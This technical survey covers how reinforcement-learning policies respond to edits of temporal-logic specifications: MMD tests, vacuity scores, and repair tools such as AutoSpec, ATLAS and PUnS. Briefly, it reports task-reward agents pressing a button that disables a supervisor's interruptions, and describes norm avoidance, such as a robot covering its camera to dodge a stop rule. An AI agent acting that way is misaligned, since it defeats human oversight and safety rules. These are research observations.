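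In the two-route example, let k be 1 if two policies take the same route and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of policies trained on one formula that take route A, and q the share of those trained on the other. The rest take route B. MMD² then simplifies to 2(p − q)², which is 0 when the shares are equal and 2 when the two formulas always lead to opposite routes.

With a limited number of seeds, the MMD estimate is rarely exactly zero, so the designer needs a threshold. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) recommends setting it by permutation. Software pools the policies from both formulas, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the MMD. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at a value that only 5% of the random splits exceed.

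This procedure also sets a minimum number of seeds. With three seeds per formula, there are only ten ways to split the six policies into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1 even if the formulas separate the policies perfectly. The lowest possible p-value is 0.029 with four seeds per formula and 0.008 with five. Comparing all pairs of five formulas takes ten tests, and a cautious designer would require a p-value of at most 0.005 in each, which takes at least six seeds per formula. Detecting a subtler change takes more seeds.

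### Formulas that share a best policy

Bacchiani proves that when an experimenter removes a clause and retrains, the policy can change even if the clause had not been influencing it. If one formula entails another, and some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1, then that policy is optimal for both under a sparse acceptance reward.

Every run that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one, so a policy that satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1 satisfies both with probability 1. Its expected reward equals this probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the policy is optimal under both formulas. The result also covers Bacchiani's potential-based shaping, which leaves the same policies optimal.

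The original two-route example doesn't have this problem because no policy satisfies the conjunction with certainty. Route B has the best score for the conjunction, 0.9, but route A scores higher than route B under the until formula. But suppose route B becomes perfectly safe.

| Behaviour | ¬hazard U goal | F goal ∧ G ¬hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 0 |
| Route B | 1 | 1 |

Under the conjunction, the learner must take route B. Under the until formula, both routes earn full reward, so the choice depends on details such as which route the learner tries first. The squared MMD between the two formulas can therefore vary even when the formulas and the environment stay the same. It is 0 if all the seeds trained on the until formula take route B, 0.5 if half of them do, and 2 if none do.

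A result of 0 therefore doesn't show that the clause about hazards after the goal is useless. The learner may have learned the safe route even though it didn't have to, and might learn a different one with other training settings.

A difference between policies trained with one seed per formula shows very little, because if each route is equally likely under the until formula, two policies trained on that formula will differ half the time. Bacchiani goes further and says that a difference between two such objectives may come only from tie-breaking and not be evidence of a causal effect. That seems too strict if the difference persists over many seeds. The stricter formula rules out route A, so adding the clause did change what this learner does. But the size of the change depends on how the learner breaks ties, and a different learner might show no change.

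The tie is not an obstacle when the formulas are equivalent. Under a sparse reward, both formulas have the same optimal policies, so a consistent difference between the trained policies must come from how the formula is written and how the software handles it. The designer wants to measure this sensitivity to wording. When one formula is stronger than the other, a score of 1 in the table for a policy trained and scored on the stronger formula is a warning that the theorem applies.

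Near-ties can cause the same trouble. If route B succeeds with probability 0.999, route A is the only best choice under the until formula. But an agent that tries route B 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, in which case the routes still look equally good.

### Why removing part of a formula is often a poor test

Before retraining on an altered formula, Bacchiani's software checks whether the alteration makes a sensible experiment. The alteration replaces one occurrence of a subformula with a constant that makes the formula easier to satisfy. The constant is "true" for something the agent must do and "false" for a condition that triggers an obligation. The software rejects the altered formula in three situations.

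- It collapses to a constant. Replacing "goal" with "true" in F goal gives a formula that every run satisfies, so all policies earn full reward.
- It collides with another alteration, meaning that two different replacements produce the same formula.
- It is equivalent to the original in the environment. Removing "never enter a hole" on a map without holes changes nothing.

Different alterations can easily produce the same formula. In the FrozenLake formula, the last clause is G(act → F reset). Replacing "reset" with "true", "F reset" with "true", or "act" with "false" makes the whole clause true, so it disappears. All three alterations leave F goal ∧ G ¬hole, so retraining on that formula can't show which part of the clause mattered.

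Bacchiani applied the checks that need only the formula to 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. Of the 4,526 occurrences of subformulas in them, only 631 (14%) passed every check, and none of those were in the three files of DeepLTL formulas. The software flagged 3,482 occurrences for collisions and 1,297 as "root-necessary", a term that Bacchiani does not define but that appears to mean that no run can satisfy the formula without satisfying the subformula. At least 884 occurrences had both flags.

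These figures overstate the problem for many designers. A collision prevents an experimenter from attributing a change to one subformula, but a designer who only wants to know what happens without the whole resetting clause can still remove it and retrain. For other purposes, the figures may be too optimistic, because the shared-optimum theorem can still invalidate some of the 631 experiments that passed, depending on the environment. The audit involved no training, so it does not show how often such experiments have misled anyone.

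Bacchiani also applied the full screen, including the check against the environment, to the formulas in the paper's training experiments. The screen rejected every proposed alteration, either as a collision or as equivalent in the environment.

### A control with incompatible objectives

To show that the formula's influence on training is measurable, Bacchiani needed two objectives that cannot share a best policy. Incomparable formulas, where neither entails the other, can still share one. For example, when route B in the two-route example is perfectly safe, taking it satisfies both ¬hazard U goal and G ¬hazard with certainty.

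Incompatible formulas, which no run can satisfy together, do solve the problem. For any policy, the probabilities of satisfying the two formulas add up to at most 1. If each formula can be satisfied with probability 1, a policy that is optimal for one satisfies the other with probability 0. Spot can confirm that two formulas are incompatible by checking that one entails the negation of the other.

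Bacchiani used FrozenLake again. One objective required the agent to visit the "act" cell and the other forbade it. Both were achievable with certainty, and the best policies for each earned the same ordinary task reward. For each objective, all 50 seeds converged to a policy that satisfied it. Bacchiani then compared how often the policies visited each state. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to seeds alone, with a p-value of 0.0005.

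The observed value is about 24 times the threshold, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Bacchiani doesn't name the kernel, so 0.618 can't be compared with values from other studies. The paper also doesn't explain how the threshold was calculated. A permutation test would give this p-value if none of 1,999 random splits reached the observed value.

Successful policies for these objectives had to differ, so the result is less surprising than it might seem from the p-value alone. It is mainly useful for confirming that the measurement detects such a difference. Before testing subtler edits, a designer can run the same kind of control and also the opposite one, training both groups on the same formula with different seeds. If the second control often exceeds the threshold, something is wrong with the test.

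In most mutation testing of learned systems, nobody can be sure that a change is harmless. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agent workflows, presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials find no significant difference. With temporal logic, however, designers can use Spot to prove that two formulas are equivalent before training starts. They can also report how often an edit has an effect, instead of a single yes or no. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) does this for neural networks by measuring the share of retrained models in which a given test detects the change.

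### Distances between formulas and between policies

Designers could avoid a lot of policy training if they could predict the effect of an edit from its size. One way to measure the size is to count the operators and propositions that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one formula's syntax tree into the other's. Another is to list all possible runs of a given length and find the share on which the two formulas disagree.

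The next table compares four variants with ¬hazard U goal. It counts runs of ten steps, where each step has the label "goal", "hazard" or nothing, which gives 59,049 possible runs. The last column is for the original two-route example, where the until formula leads to route A.

| Variant | Changes to the tree | Share of runs that differ | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal ∧ (¬hazard W goal) | 4 | 0 | Route A |
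| ¬hazard W goal | 1 | 0.002% | Route A or standing still |
| G ¬hazard | 2 | 48% | Standing still |
| G ¬hazard ∧ F goal | 3 | 48% | Route B |

The variant with the most changes to its syntax tree has the same meaning as the original. Changing until to weak until takes one edit and affects only one of 59,049 runs, the one where nothing happens at any step. An agent can produce that run by standing still, so the change can make the agent useless. The last two variants each differ from the until formula on about 48% of runs, but the two lead to different behaviour.

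Counting the runs that separate two formulas is a poor way to predict whether the policy will change, because the count ignores the environment. Some of those runs may be impossible in that environment, while others may be the ones the best policy produces. Changing the probability of drifting into the hazard on route A from 0.09 to 0.11 leaves both distances between the until formula and the conjunction the same, but changes whether the two formulas have the same best route.

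Weighting runs by their probability gives a useful guarantee, but only about scores. Let δ be the highest probability with which any policy produces a run on which formulas φ and ψ disagree. Switching from φ to ψ then changes every policy's score by at most δ. The best policy for φ may lose up to δ while another policy gains up to δ, so its score on ψ is within 2δ of the highest possible.

That still allows a complete change of behaviour. With a drift probability of 0.11, δ is 0.11 for the until formula and the conjunction. Route A scores 0.89 on the conjunction and route B scores 0.9, so keeping route A would lower the score by only 0.01, well within the limit of 0.22. But a learner that finds the best policy for the conjunction will switch to route B.

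The distance between policies also depends on how the designer measures it. Comparing their scores treats two policies as identical if they succeed equally often by different routes. Counting the states in which they choose different actions can overstate the difference, because it includes states that neither policy visits, where a learner's choices may be arbitrary. Comparing how often they visit each state avoids both problems, but it can pick up differences that the designer doesn't care about, such as which of two equally safe corridors the robot uses. It is best to choose the measure before looking at the results, since with enough measures one is likely to show a difference by chance.

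The experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest that the environment matters just as much for other kinds of edit. They changed the discount factor for agents trained with PPO in two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, 20% of the new values had a detectable effect on success, compared with all of them in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. The algorithm mattered too, since 80% of the new discount factors had a detectable effect when they trained the CartPole agents with DQN, which learns a value for each action.

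## Checking which clauses the trained policy used

A policy can satisfy a formula in every episode without encountering the situation that one of the formula's clauses covers. Suppose a delivery robot has the rule "if the battery is low, eventually return to the charger", but every training and test episode ends before the battery runs down. The robot satisfies the rule with probability 1, but nobody knows what it would do with a low battery. The rule is a vacuous clause, meaning a part of the formula that had no effect on whether the successful runs satisfied it. Comparing scores across formulas doesn't reveal this either, unless one of the other formulas makes the clause affect the score.

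### Vacuity in hardware and software verification

The idea comes from model checking, in which software tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. A typical formula is G(request → F grant), which means "every request eventually gets a grant". A circuit that never issues a request satisfies this formula, even if it could never issue a grant. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying this problem and finding an efficient way to detect it. It describes vacuity checks as a standard step in commercial model checkers.

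*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists common causes in hardware: a trigger that never occurs, a model of the environment that rules out too much, and a signal name that doesn't match the design. All three can also occur in reinforcement learning. If the labelling function produces "low_battery" but the formula refers to "battery_low", the rule never applies, whatever the policy does.

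Some clauses never affect whether a run satisfies the specification. In "p or eventually p", the first p is redundant because "eventually" includes the present. Other clauses matter on some runs but not others, so a tester has to look at what the system did. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) covers both kinds, and treats a run that never meets a rule's precondition as useless for testing that rule.

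When a rule has a time window, a run tests the rule only if the trigger occurs within that window. Suppose a rule applies from 4 to 6 seconds after a starting point, and the starting point can lie anywhere from 1 to 2 seconds into the run. The trigger then counts only if it occurs between 5 and 8 seconds into the run, so a trigger at 3 seconds doesn't test the rule.

### Making the reset impossible

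Bacchiani applies the same idea to learned policies. In the FrozenLake example, the formula is

$$\varphi = F\,\text{goal} \wedge G\,\neg\text{hole} \wedge G(\text{act} \rightarrow F\,\text{reset}).$$

As described earlier, one successful path passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". To find out whether the reset mattered, the software replaces "reset" with "false" and checks the same runs again. "Eventually false" can never hold, so the last clause now forbids "act" altogether:

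$$\varphi_{\text{hard}} = F\,\text{goal} \wedge G\,\neg\text{hole} \wedge G\,\neg\text{act}.$$

The path that avoids "act" still passes the harder formula, so its success didn't depend on the possibility of a reset, but the path through "act" fails and therefore needed its reset. This test rechecks recorded runs, whereas the ablations described earlier made the formula easier and retrained the policy. Without retraining, ties between optimal policies can't distort the result.

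The vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its successful runs that also satisfy the harder formula. Every run that satisfies the harder formula satisfies the original, so the score is a ratio of two satisfaction probabilities:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi, \varphi_{\text{hard}})}{P_{\text{sat}}(\pi, \varphi)}.$$

A policy that avoids "act" in 30% of its runs and takes the other path in 70% scores 0.3. The score is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

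A high vacuity score may come from the environment rather than the learner. If an alarm outside the robot's control sounds in only 30% of episodes, a rule about alarms is idle in the other 70%, and no policy that always succeeds can score below 0.7. Bacchiani therefore also calculates the environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score among all policies whose satisfaction probability is at least a chosen level η. Without the threshold η, a policy could lower its score by failing whenever the alarm stayed silent.

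In small environments, software can find the floor exactly. It picks a candidate value v and looks for a policy with

$$P_{\text{sat}}(\pi, \varphi) \ge \eta \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{sat}}(\pi, \varphi_{\text{hard}}) \le v\,P_{\text{sat}}(\pi, \varphi).$$

The policy must succeed often enough, and at most a share v of its successes may leave the clause idle. For a fixed v, finding such a policy is a linear program, which solvers handle well. The software then raises or lowers v to narrow down the smallest value that works.

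The score has two weaknesses, the first of which concerns plain prohibitions such as G ¬hole. Making this clause harder in the same way means replacing "hole" with "true". No run can satisfy the result, so the clause always scores 0 and seems to matter even on a map where no route goes near a hole. Bacchiani flags such cases and doesn't count them as ordinary evidence.

The score also depends on how the formula is written. Suppose the consequence is "eventually reset or eventually reset". If the software makes only one copy impossible, the other still holds, so each copy scores 1 even for a policy that always resets. Replacing both at once gives the right answer. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls the early definitions of vacuity syntactic because they rely on replacing a piece of the written formula. It also describes later work on pieces that occur more than once.

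### One formula, three rewards

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake policies with 50 seeds for each of three rewards: the task reward, which ignored the formula; the sparse acceptance reward; and the sparse reward with potential-based shaping. The floor for "reset" was 0 because the path through "act" is as short and as successful as the other path.

To compare the rewards, Bacchiani took each policy's vacuity score and subtracted the average score of the other learned policies that performed about equally well. A positive difference, or excess, means that the policy left the reset clause idle more than those other policies did.

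| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval | Satisfying policies that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Nothing on this map is random, so a policy with fixed actions follows a single path and scores either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the 50 sparse-reward policies, and the other two counts are those that reproduce the reported averages. One policy trained on the task reward has no score because it didn't satisfy the formula.

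With the same formula, 88% of policies trained with the sparse reward avoided the trigger, compared with 57% of those trained with the task reward. This is likely because an exploring agent that enters "act" earns the sparse reward only if it also happens to reach "reset", so routes that avoid "act" are rewarded more often early in training. The two routes are equally good in the end, but by then the learner may have settled on avoiding "act".

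The evidence that shaping encourages use of the clause is weaker. The interval for shaping lies below zero, but the comparison is with an average that includes the sparse-reward policies, which raise it. The shares for shaping and the task reward alone are 48% and 57%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The task-reward results also show that satisfying a formula can be weak evidence of how a policy was trained. The reward did not depend on the formula, yet 49 of 50 policies satisfied all of it, and 21 of those performed the reset because "reset" lay on their way to the goal.

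Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. These checks make it less likely that the effect depends on one particular setting. But the evidence still comes from one small map in one paper, and the learners stored their values in tables, so the effect may not carry over to neural networks.

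The next step for an engineer after a finding like this is to test the policy in situations that trigger the clause. Bacchiani also recommends choosing, or retraining towards, the policy that uses the clause, but that can be bad advice. Under "whenever there is a mess, there is eventually no mess", a robot that makes messes and cleans them up scores 0, while one that never makes a mess scores 1, and most people would prefer the second.

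In other tasks, avoiding the trigger is the problem. A robot that must stop whenever its camera detects a person could satisfy the rule by covering the camera. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies a related behaviour, norm avoidance, and distinguishes cases where the agent causes a norm to stop applying from cases where something else does. The vacuity score doesn't make this distinction, so someone has to look at how the policy avoids the trigger and decide whether that is acceptable.

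### When the map or chance explains the result

In Taxi, a standard grid world, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that if the taxi enters a maintenance-warning state, it must later visit a location called R. Policies trained with all three rewards completed the trip within the 22-step limit and never entered the warning state, so they never triggered the rule.

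Bacchiani attributes this to the environment, but each reward had only five seeds. Even if 45% of the policies trained with a given reward entered the warning state, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the five did. A floor of 1 would settle the question, because no successful policy could then use the rule.

OfficeWorld, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail to an office, has a rule against touching decorations. The map has a route around them that adds no steps, and the agents avoided them under every reward, including the one that ignored the formula. An engineer can keep such a rule as a safety check, but should record that the agents satisfied it because of the map's layout. If someone later moves the decorations, the old results are no longer evidence that the agent will avoid them.

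The environment can also force a policy to use a clause. In a simulated water tank, the controller has to keep the water level within limits and, after opening or closing a valve, stay in the new mode for a minimum time. The rules about switching had a vacuity score of 0 with both the sparse and the shaped reward, which means the policies did face the situation those rules cover. They faced it because the tank's dynamics make switching necessary.

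In a second OfficeWorld result, the formula allowed the agent to collect coffee first or mail first, and all 150 policies satisfied it with the same return. Each order went unused in roughly half of the policies, with no clear difference between rewards, so chance, rather than the reward, explains which order a policy used. Leaving one order unused is not a fault in itself, because the formula allows either. An engineer who needs to know that the robot can do both would have to test the unused order separately.

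### When the policy fails the formula

Vacuity is worth measuring only once a policy succeeds. On the 9-by-9 grid mentioned earlier, from research on shields that block unsafe actions, the shaped reward produced a satisfying policy in all 28 seeds, within at most 3,000 episodes. The task and sparse rewards never did, even in checks of up to one million episodes. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, the shaped reward succeeded 11 out of 11 times, and the other two never succeeded.

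These grids have rules about bombs and the enemy, but the failed policies produced no successful runs in which to check whether those rules mattered. The shaped policies show that the task is possible, so an engineer should try changing the reward, the exploration or the order of training before concluding that the formula is at fault.

A smaller gap may only mean that training was too short. In one task, the agent must fetch gold without drinking whisky, which makes its later actions unreliable. Training with the task reward produced a policy that fully satisfied the specification in 27 of 50 seeds, compared with all 50 for each of the other rewards. With more training, the task reward matched the others.

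More training doesn't help if the reward and the formula conflict. In another grid world, the agent could press a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting it, but the formula forbade pressing it. Policies trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds. Policies trained with the formula never pressed it, and they satisfied the formula in half of their episodes, which was the most that the random interruptions allowed. The engineer has to decide whether the reward or the formula describes the job correctly before asking which clauses the policy used.

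### Putting the policy in the missing situation

Bacchiani did not force the trigger on any trained policy, so the claim that an idle clause predicts fragile behaviour has not been tested directly. Experiments on a related problem give it some support. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals was correct. The agents had memory, but they learned to take a different path for each colour, so they could tell the goal from their position without remembering the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, which they had never needed to handle during training, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

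The training method can affect whether an agent learns a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor in which an agent has to collect a key before opening a door. An agent that always starts near the key can learn to infer from its position that it has the key, and then fails if it starts beside the door. In three simple environments, agents trained on the total value of each action failed away from their usual routes, while agents trained on the advantage (how much better an action is than the average in that situation) coped. The advantage gives less weight to situations that the policy meets often, so rare ones have more influence on learning.

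These agents used neural networks, which can ignore information that seems unnecessary. Bacchiani's learners use tables with separate entries for "reset still required" and "no reset required", so they can't confuse the two. But a table can still contain poor values for situations the learner rarely encountered, so the policy can be optimal from its usual start but do badly from the "act" cell.

An engineer can check this by starting episodes in the "act" cell, with the automaton in a state where a reset is still required, and measuring how often the policy resets and reaches the goal. The start has to leave enough time to do both. Some failures may be unavoidable, so it also helps to calculate or train the best policy from the same start for comparison.

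If the policy does badly, the engineer can add such starts to its training, which gives the learner practice at resetting without extra reward for entering "act". If the learner uses a table, this doesn't change which actions are best from the ordinary start. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so the engineer should test the ordinary start again after retraining.

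## Repairing a formula or training on several

When a formula or its labels are wrong, a designer can repair the formula, train on several candidate formulas at once, grade violations by severity, or allow for errors in the labels. Each remedy has a drawback, and some change the task. More training doesn't help. Neither does minimising automata or using embeddings that treat equivalent formulas alike, because these methods only remove differences in wording.

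### Tightening a formula when training fails

A formula can be correct but give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which finds the part of a task where training failed and makes that part more specific.

AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a language for tasks on finite runs. A SpectRL task consists of steps such as "reach this region while staying in that safe area", which the designer combines with "then" and "or". Software turns the task into a graph in which each node is a region and each edge is the job of getting from one region to another without leaving a safe area. For example, "reach MID, then reach GOAL" becomes start → MID → GOAL.

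An existing learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge. AutoSpec runs each policy many times and picks out the edges whose success rate falls below a threshold, which was 0.99 in the experiments. For a failing edge from region u to region v, it collects sample runs and tries four repairs in this order:

- SeqRefine shrinks the target and the safe area. It keeps only the part of v inside the convex hull of the states where runs arrived, meaning the shape a rubber band would take around those points. It also takes the last few states of each run that ended somewhere unsafe and removes their convex hull from the safe area.
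- AddRefine adds a waypoint. It takes the midpoints of successful runs, makes their convex hull a new region, and splits the edge into two shorter ones.
- PastRefine shrinks u. It looks for a flat boundary between the starting states that led to success and those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side.
- OrRefine adds a detour. If another region w already has an edge to v, it adds an edge from u to w.

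AutoSpec retrains the edge after each attempt and keeps the first repair that lifts success above the threshold.

In the paper's nine-room example, a robot has to reach MID and then GOAL, but part of MID is a trap the robot can't leave. The policy for the first edge earns full reward anywhere in MID, so the reward doesn't teach it to avoid the trap. Whenever it ends there, the policy for the next edge cannot reach GOAL. AutoSpec compares the places in MID from which runs reached GOAL with those from which they didn't, then redraws MID to exclude the trap.

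A run that gets stuck never reaches GOAL, so it already violates the original formula. Excluding exactly the trap therefore doesn't change which possible runs satisfy the formula, and it wouldn't help a learner that maximised the chance of completing the whole task. The repair helps here because this algorithm trains each edge separately. This is another case where two formulas that accept the same runs in an environment can lead to different policies.

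AutoSpec's soundness theorem guarantees that every run satisfying the repaired formula also satisfies the original. In OrRefine, for example, both legs of the detour through w must stay in the original edge's safe area, so a run that takes the detour still gets from u to v safely. A policy's success rate on the original formula is therefore at least as high as its rate on the repaired one.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired task is as achievable as the original. The repaired formula accepts no additional runs, so the best possible success rate can only stay the same or fall. It could fall, for instance, if the convex hull of some failed runs covers a passage that a better policy could have used. A repair therefore helps only a learner that falls short of the best policy. AutoSpec may also fail to find a repair when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no sound method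 can always find one, because it is undecidable in general whether a policy meets even a simple requirement to reach a region.

They tested the repairs on nine-room maps, each with a different problem, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Repair | Problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine (target) | The goal region includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine (safe area) | The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
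| AddRefine | The route crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | The goal is out of reach from some starting states | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the direct route was blocked and never succeeded, and OrRefine made the task possible by adding a detour.

Some of these gains may come from easier tests instead of better policies. In these maps, the software draws an edge's start and goal positions from its source and target regions, and the repairs shrink those regions. Removing a bad starting state helps if an earlier policy can steer the robot elsewhere, but not if the robot's task begins there. All four final rates are also below the threshold of 0.99, so the published procedure would have rejected these repairs, though they seem to have been kept in the experiments.

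On a map of 100 rooms, AutoSpec's effect depended on the learning algorithm. DiRL explores one edge thoroughly before moving on, and its success rate rose from almost 0% to about 60% with AutoSpec. LSTS spreads its training over all the edges, and none of its runs reached the last few regions. AutoSpec needs some successful runs, so it could not repair the edges leading to those regions. On five random maps, DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the rate was about 60% according to the main text and about 50% according to the appendix.

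These rates are products of the success rates of single edges, not counts of complete runs. A product can be misleading when one policy's stopping point affects how well the next one does, as in the trap example. The repairs also need extra training. On the random maps, AutoSpec trained four to seven more policies per seed, which raised the average computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

### Making the smallest edit

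AutoSpec can make a task easier to learn, but it has no information about requirements that the designer forgot. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024), Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues let the designer supply that information by marking example runs as good or bad. Their tool, ATLAS, then searches for an LTL formula that is true on every good run and false on every bad one.

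In one example, a robot arm has to reach a green region and avoid a red one, so the formula is F green ∧ G ¬red. The designer then decides that the arm should also visit a blue region, and labels each run good or bad depending on whether the arm visits blue. Many formulas fit these labels. The shortest is F blue, but it drops both original requirements.

To avoid this, ATLAS keeps as much of the old formula as it can. It counts how many of the links between operators and their parts in the old syntax tree each candidate formula preserves. Among the candidates that preserve the most links, it chooses the smallest. The old tree has five links, and F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue preserves all of them.

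ATLAS can also weaken a formula. One rule for a radiation therapy machine requires a protective spreader to be in place whenever the machine is in X-ray mode. This forbids removing the spreader just before leaving X-ray mode, even with the beam off. ATLAS uses marked runs to find a weaker rule, which requires the spreader only when the machine is in X-ray mode and the beam fires. AutoSpec could not make this repair because it only makes formulas stricter.

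As with the edits compared earlier, a small change to the text can change behaviour a lot. Adding the clause G ¬green to the arm's formula would also preserve all five links but make the task impossible. The good runs, rather than the edit distance, rule that formula out. But the intended repair may not change the best policy if the blue region is on the way to the green one.

The result also depends on which runs the designer marks as good or bad. If every good run visits green before blue, the order might be a coincidence or a requirement. ATLAS treats it as a coincidence, because requiring the order with F(green ∧ F blue) would break the link between "eventually" and "green". A designer who cares about the order has to include a bad run that visits blue first.

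Zhang and colleagues measured how many problems ATLAS solved and how fast, but they did not train a learner on the repaired formulas. After a repair, the designer still has to retrain the learner and can then score the old and new policies on both the original and repaired formulas, as described earlier.

### Training on several candidate formulas

When the designer can't tell which formula is right, the learner can train on all the plausible ones. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, describe the task by a belief, which gives each candidate formula φ a probability P(φ) of being the right one. Let s(φ) be 1 if a run satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. The paper proposes four criteria for rewarding the run:

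- Most likely formula: the reward is s(φ) for the candidate with the highest probability.
- Widest coverage: the reward is the sum of s(φ) over all candidates, whatever their probabilities.
- Least regret: the reward is the sum of P(φ)s(φ), so likelier candidates count for more.
- Bounded risk: the software keeps the likeliest candidates until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then uses the least-regret sum for those alone.

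If the belief is accurate, the least-regret policy has the highest chance of satisfying the right formula.

Widest coverage and least regret can lead to opposite behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a small map and can move to any of four corners. One corner is forbidden under every candidate, and the others are W0, W1 and W2. The three candidates are:

- visit W1 and never W2, with probability 0.05
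- visit W0 and never W2, with probability 0.15
- visit W2, with probability 0.8.

No run can satisfy all three, so the agent has to choose.

| Behaviour | Widest-coverage reward | Least-regret reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit W0 and W1, avoid W2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Visit W2 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −0.05 − 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.6 |

The trained agents behaved as expected from these numbers. The agent trained for widest coverage visited W0 and W1, although this has only a 20% chance of being right, while the agent trained for least regret visited W2. Shah and colleagues recommend widest coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and least regret when software has inferred the formulas from demonstrations.

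If one run can satisfy every candidate, the criteria differ mainly in how much the agent does. In another example, three candidates each require a visit to a different corner, with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Widest coverage and least regret both lead the agent to visit all three corners. The most-likely criterion guarantees a visit only to the first, and bounded risk with δ = 0.3 drops the candidate whose probability is 0.25.

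Two of the criteria, widest coverage and most likely formula, also depend on wording because they treat equivalent formulas as separate candidates. Suppose the list in the table's example contains three equivalent versions of "visit W2". Visiting W2 then satisfies three of the five candidates, so widest coverage switches to that behaviour. If there are six versions and they split the probability of 0.8 equally, each has a probability of about 0.13, and the most likely formula becomes "visit W0 and never W2". The choice under least regret doesn't change, because the versions' probabilities still add up to 0.8. A designer can avoid the problem by using Spot to find equivalent candidates and merging them before training.

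Using a belief over several formulas can also protect against confusing "until" with "eventually plus always". Suppose the designer in the original two-route example is 60% sure of the until formula. Route A satisfies only that formula, so it has a 60% chance of satisfying the right one. Route B has a 90% chance whichever formula is right, so least regret selects route B, while the most-likely criterion selects route A. Least regret would select route A only if the designer were more than 90% sure of the until formula.

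However, the reward that Shah and colleagues construct would not reflect this difference. Under it, an episode ends once every candidate formula has succeeded, has failed or has only safety rules left, and a candidate with only safety rules left counts as a success. On route A, the episode would therefore end too early to distinguish the formulas, as in the test runs that stop at the goal.

Shah and colleagues also tested the criteria on a robot arm that set a dinner table. It had to place eight items, including three that formed a stack and so had to be placed in a fixed order. Software inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 human demonstrations. The correct formula was only the fourth most likely of these. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated episodes for each criterion.

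| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Episodes with a violation | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Bounded risk, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Bounded risk, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely formula | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so the arm trained on it broke that rule in about half the episodes. Bounded risk with δ = 0.3 excluded the correct formula, but the arm still made few mistakes, presumably because the three remaining candidates together contained the necessary rules. Least regret was the safest, but the arm used the fewest of the 6,720 valid orders because it also tried to obey rules that appeared only in wrong candidates.

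The main drawback is the size of the learning problem. Combining the automaton's 3,025 states with the 256 arrangements of the table gave a product of 774,400 states. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Bounded risk with δ = 0.1 was almost as safe with about a seventh of the states. All four criteria also depend on the candidate set. If no candidate had included the stacking order, none of the criteria would have rewarded the arm for following it.

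### Grading violations by how bad they are

An ordinary "always p" formula is false whether p fails once or never holds at all. Tabuada and Neider introduced robust LTL in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) to distinguish such cases. In *A science of CPS robustness*, Tabuada explains the new meaning of "always p" through the four ordinary formulas G p, FG p, GF p and F p. Each entails the next, so a run can satisfy all four, only the last three, only the last two, only the last, or none, which gives five truth values.

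| Value | Behaviour of p on an infinite run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step |
| 0111 | It fails at a finite number of steps |
| 0011 | It holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | It holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | It never holds |

Discounted LTL also grades violations of "always", but by how late the first one comes.

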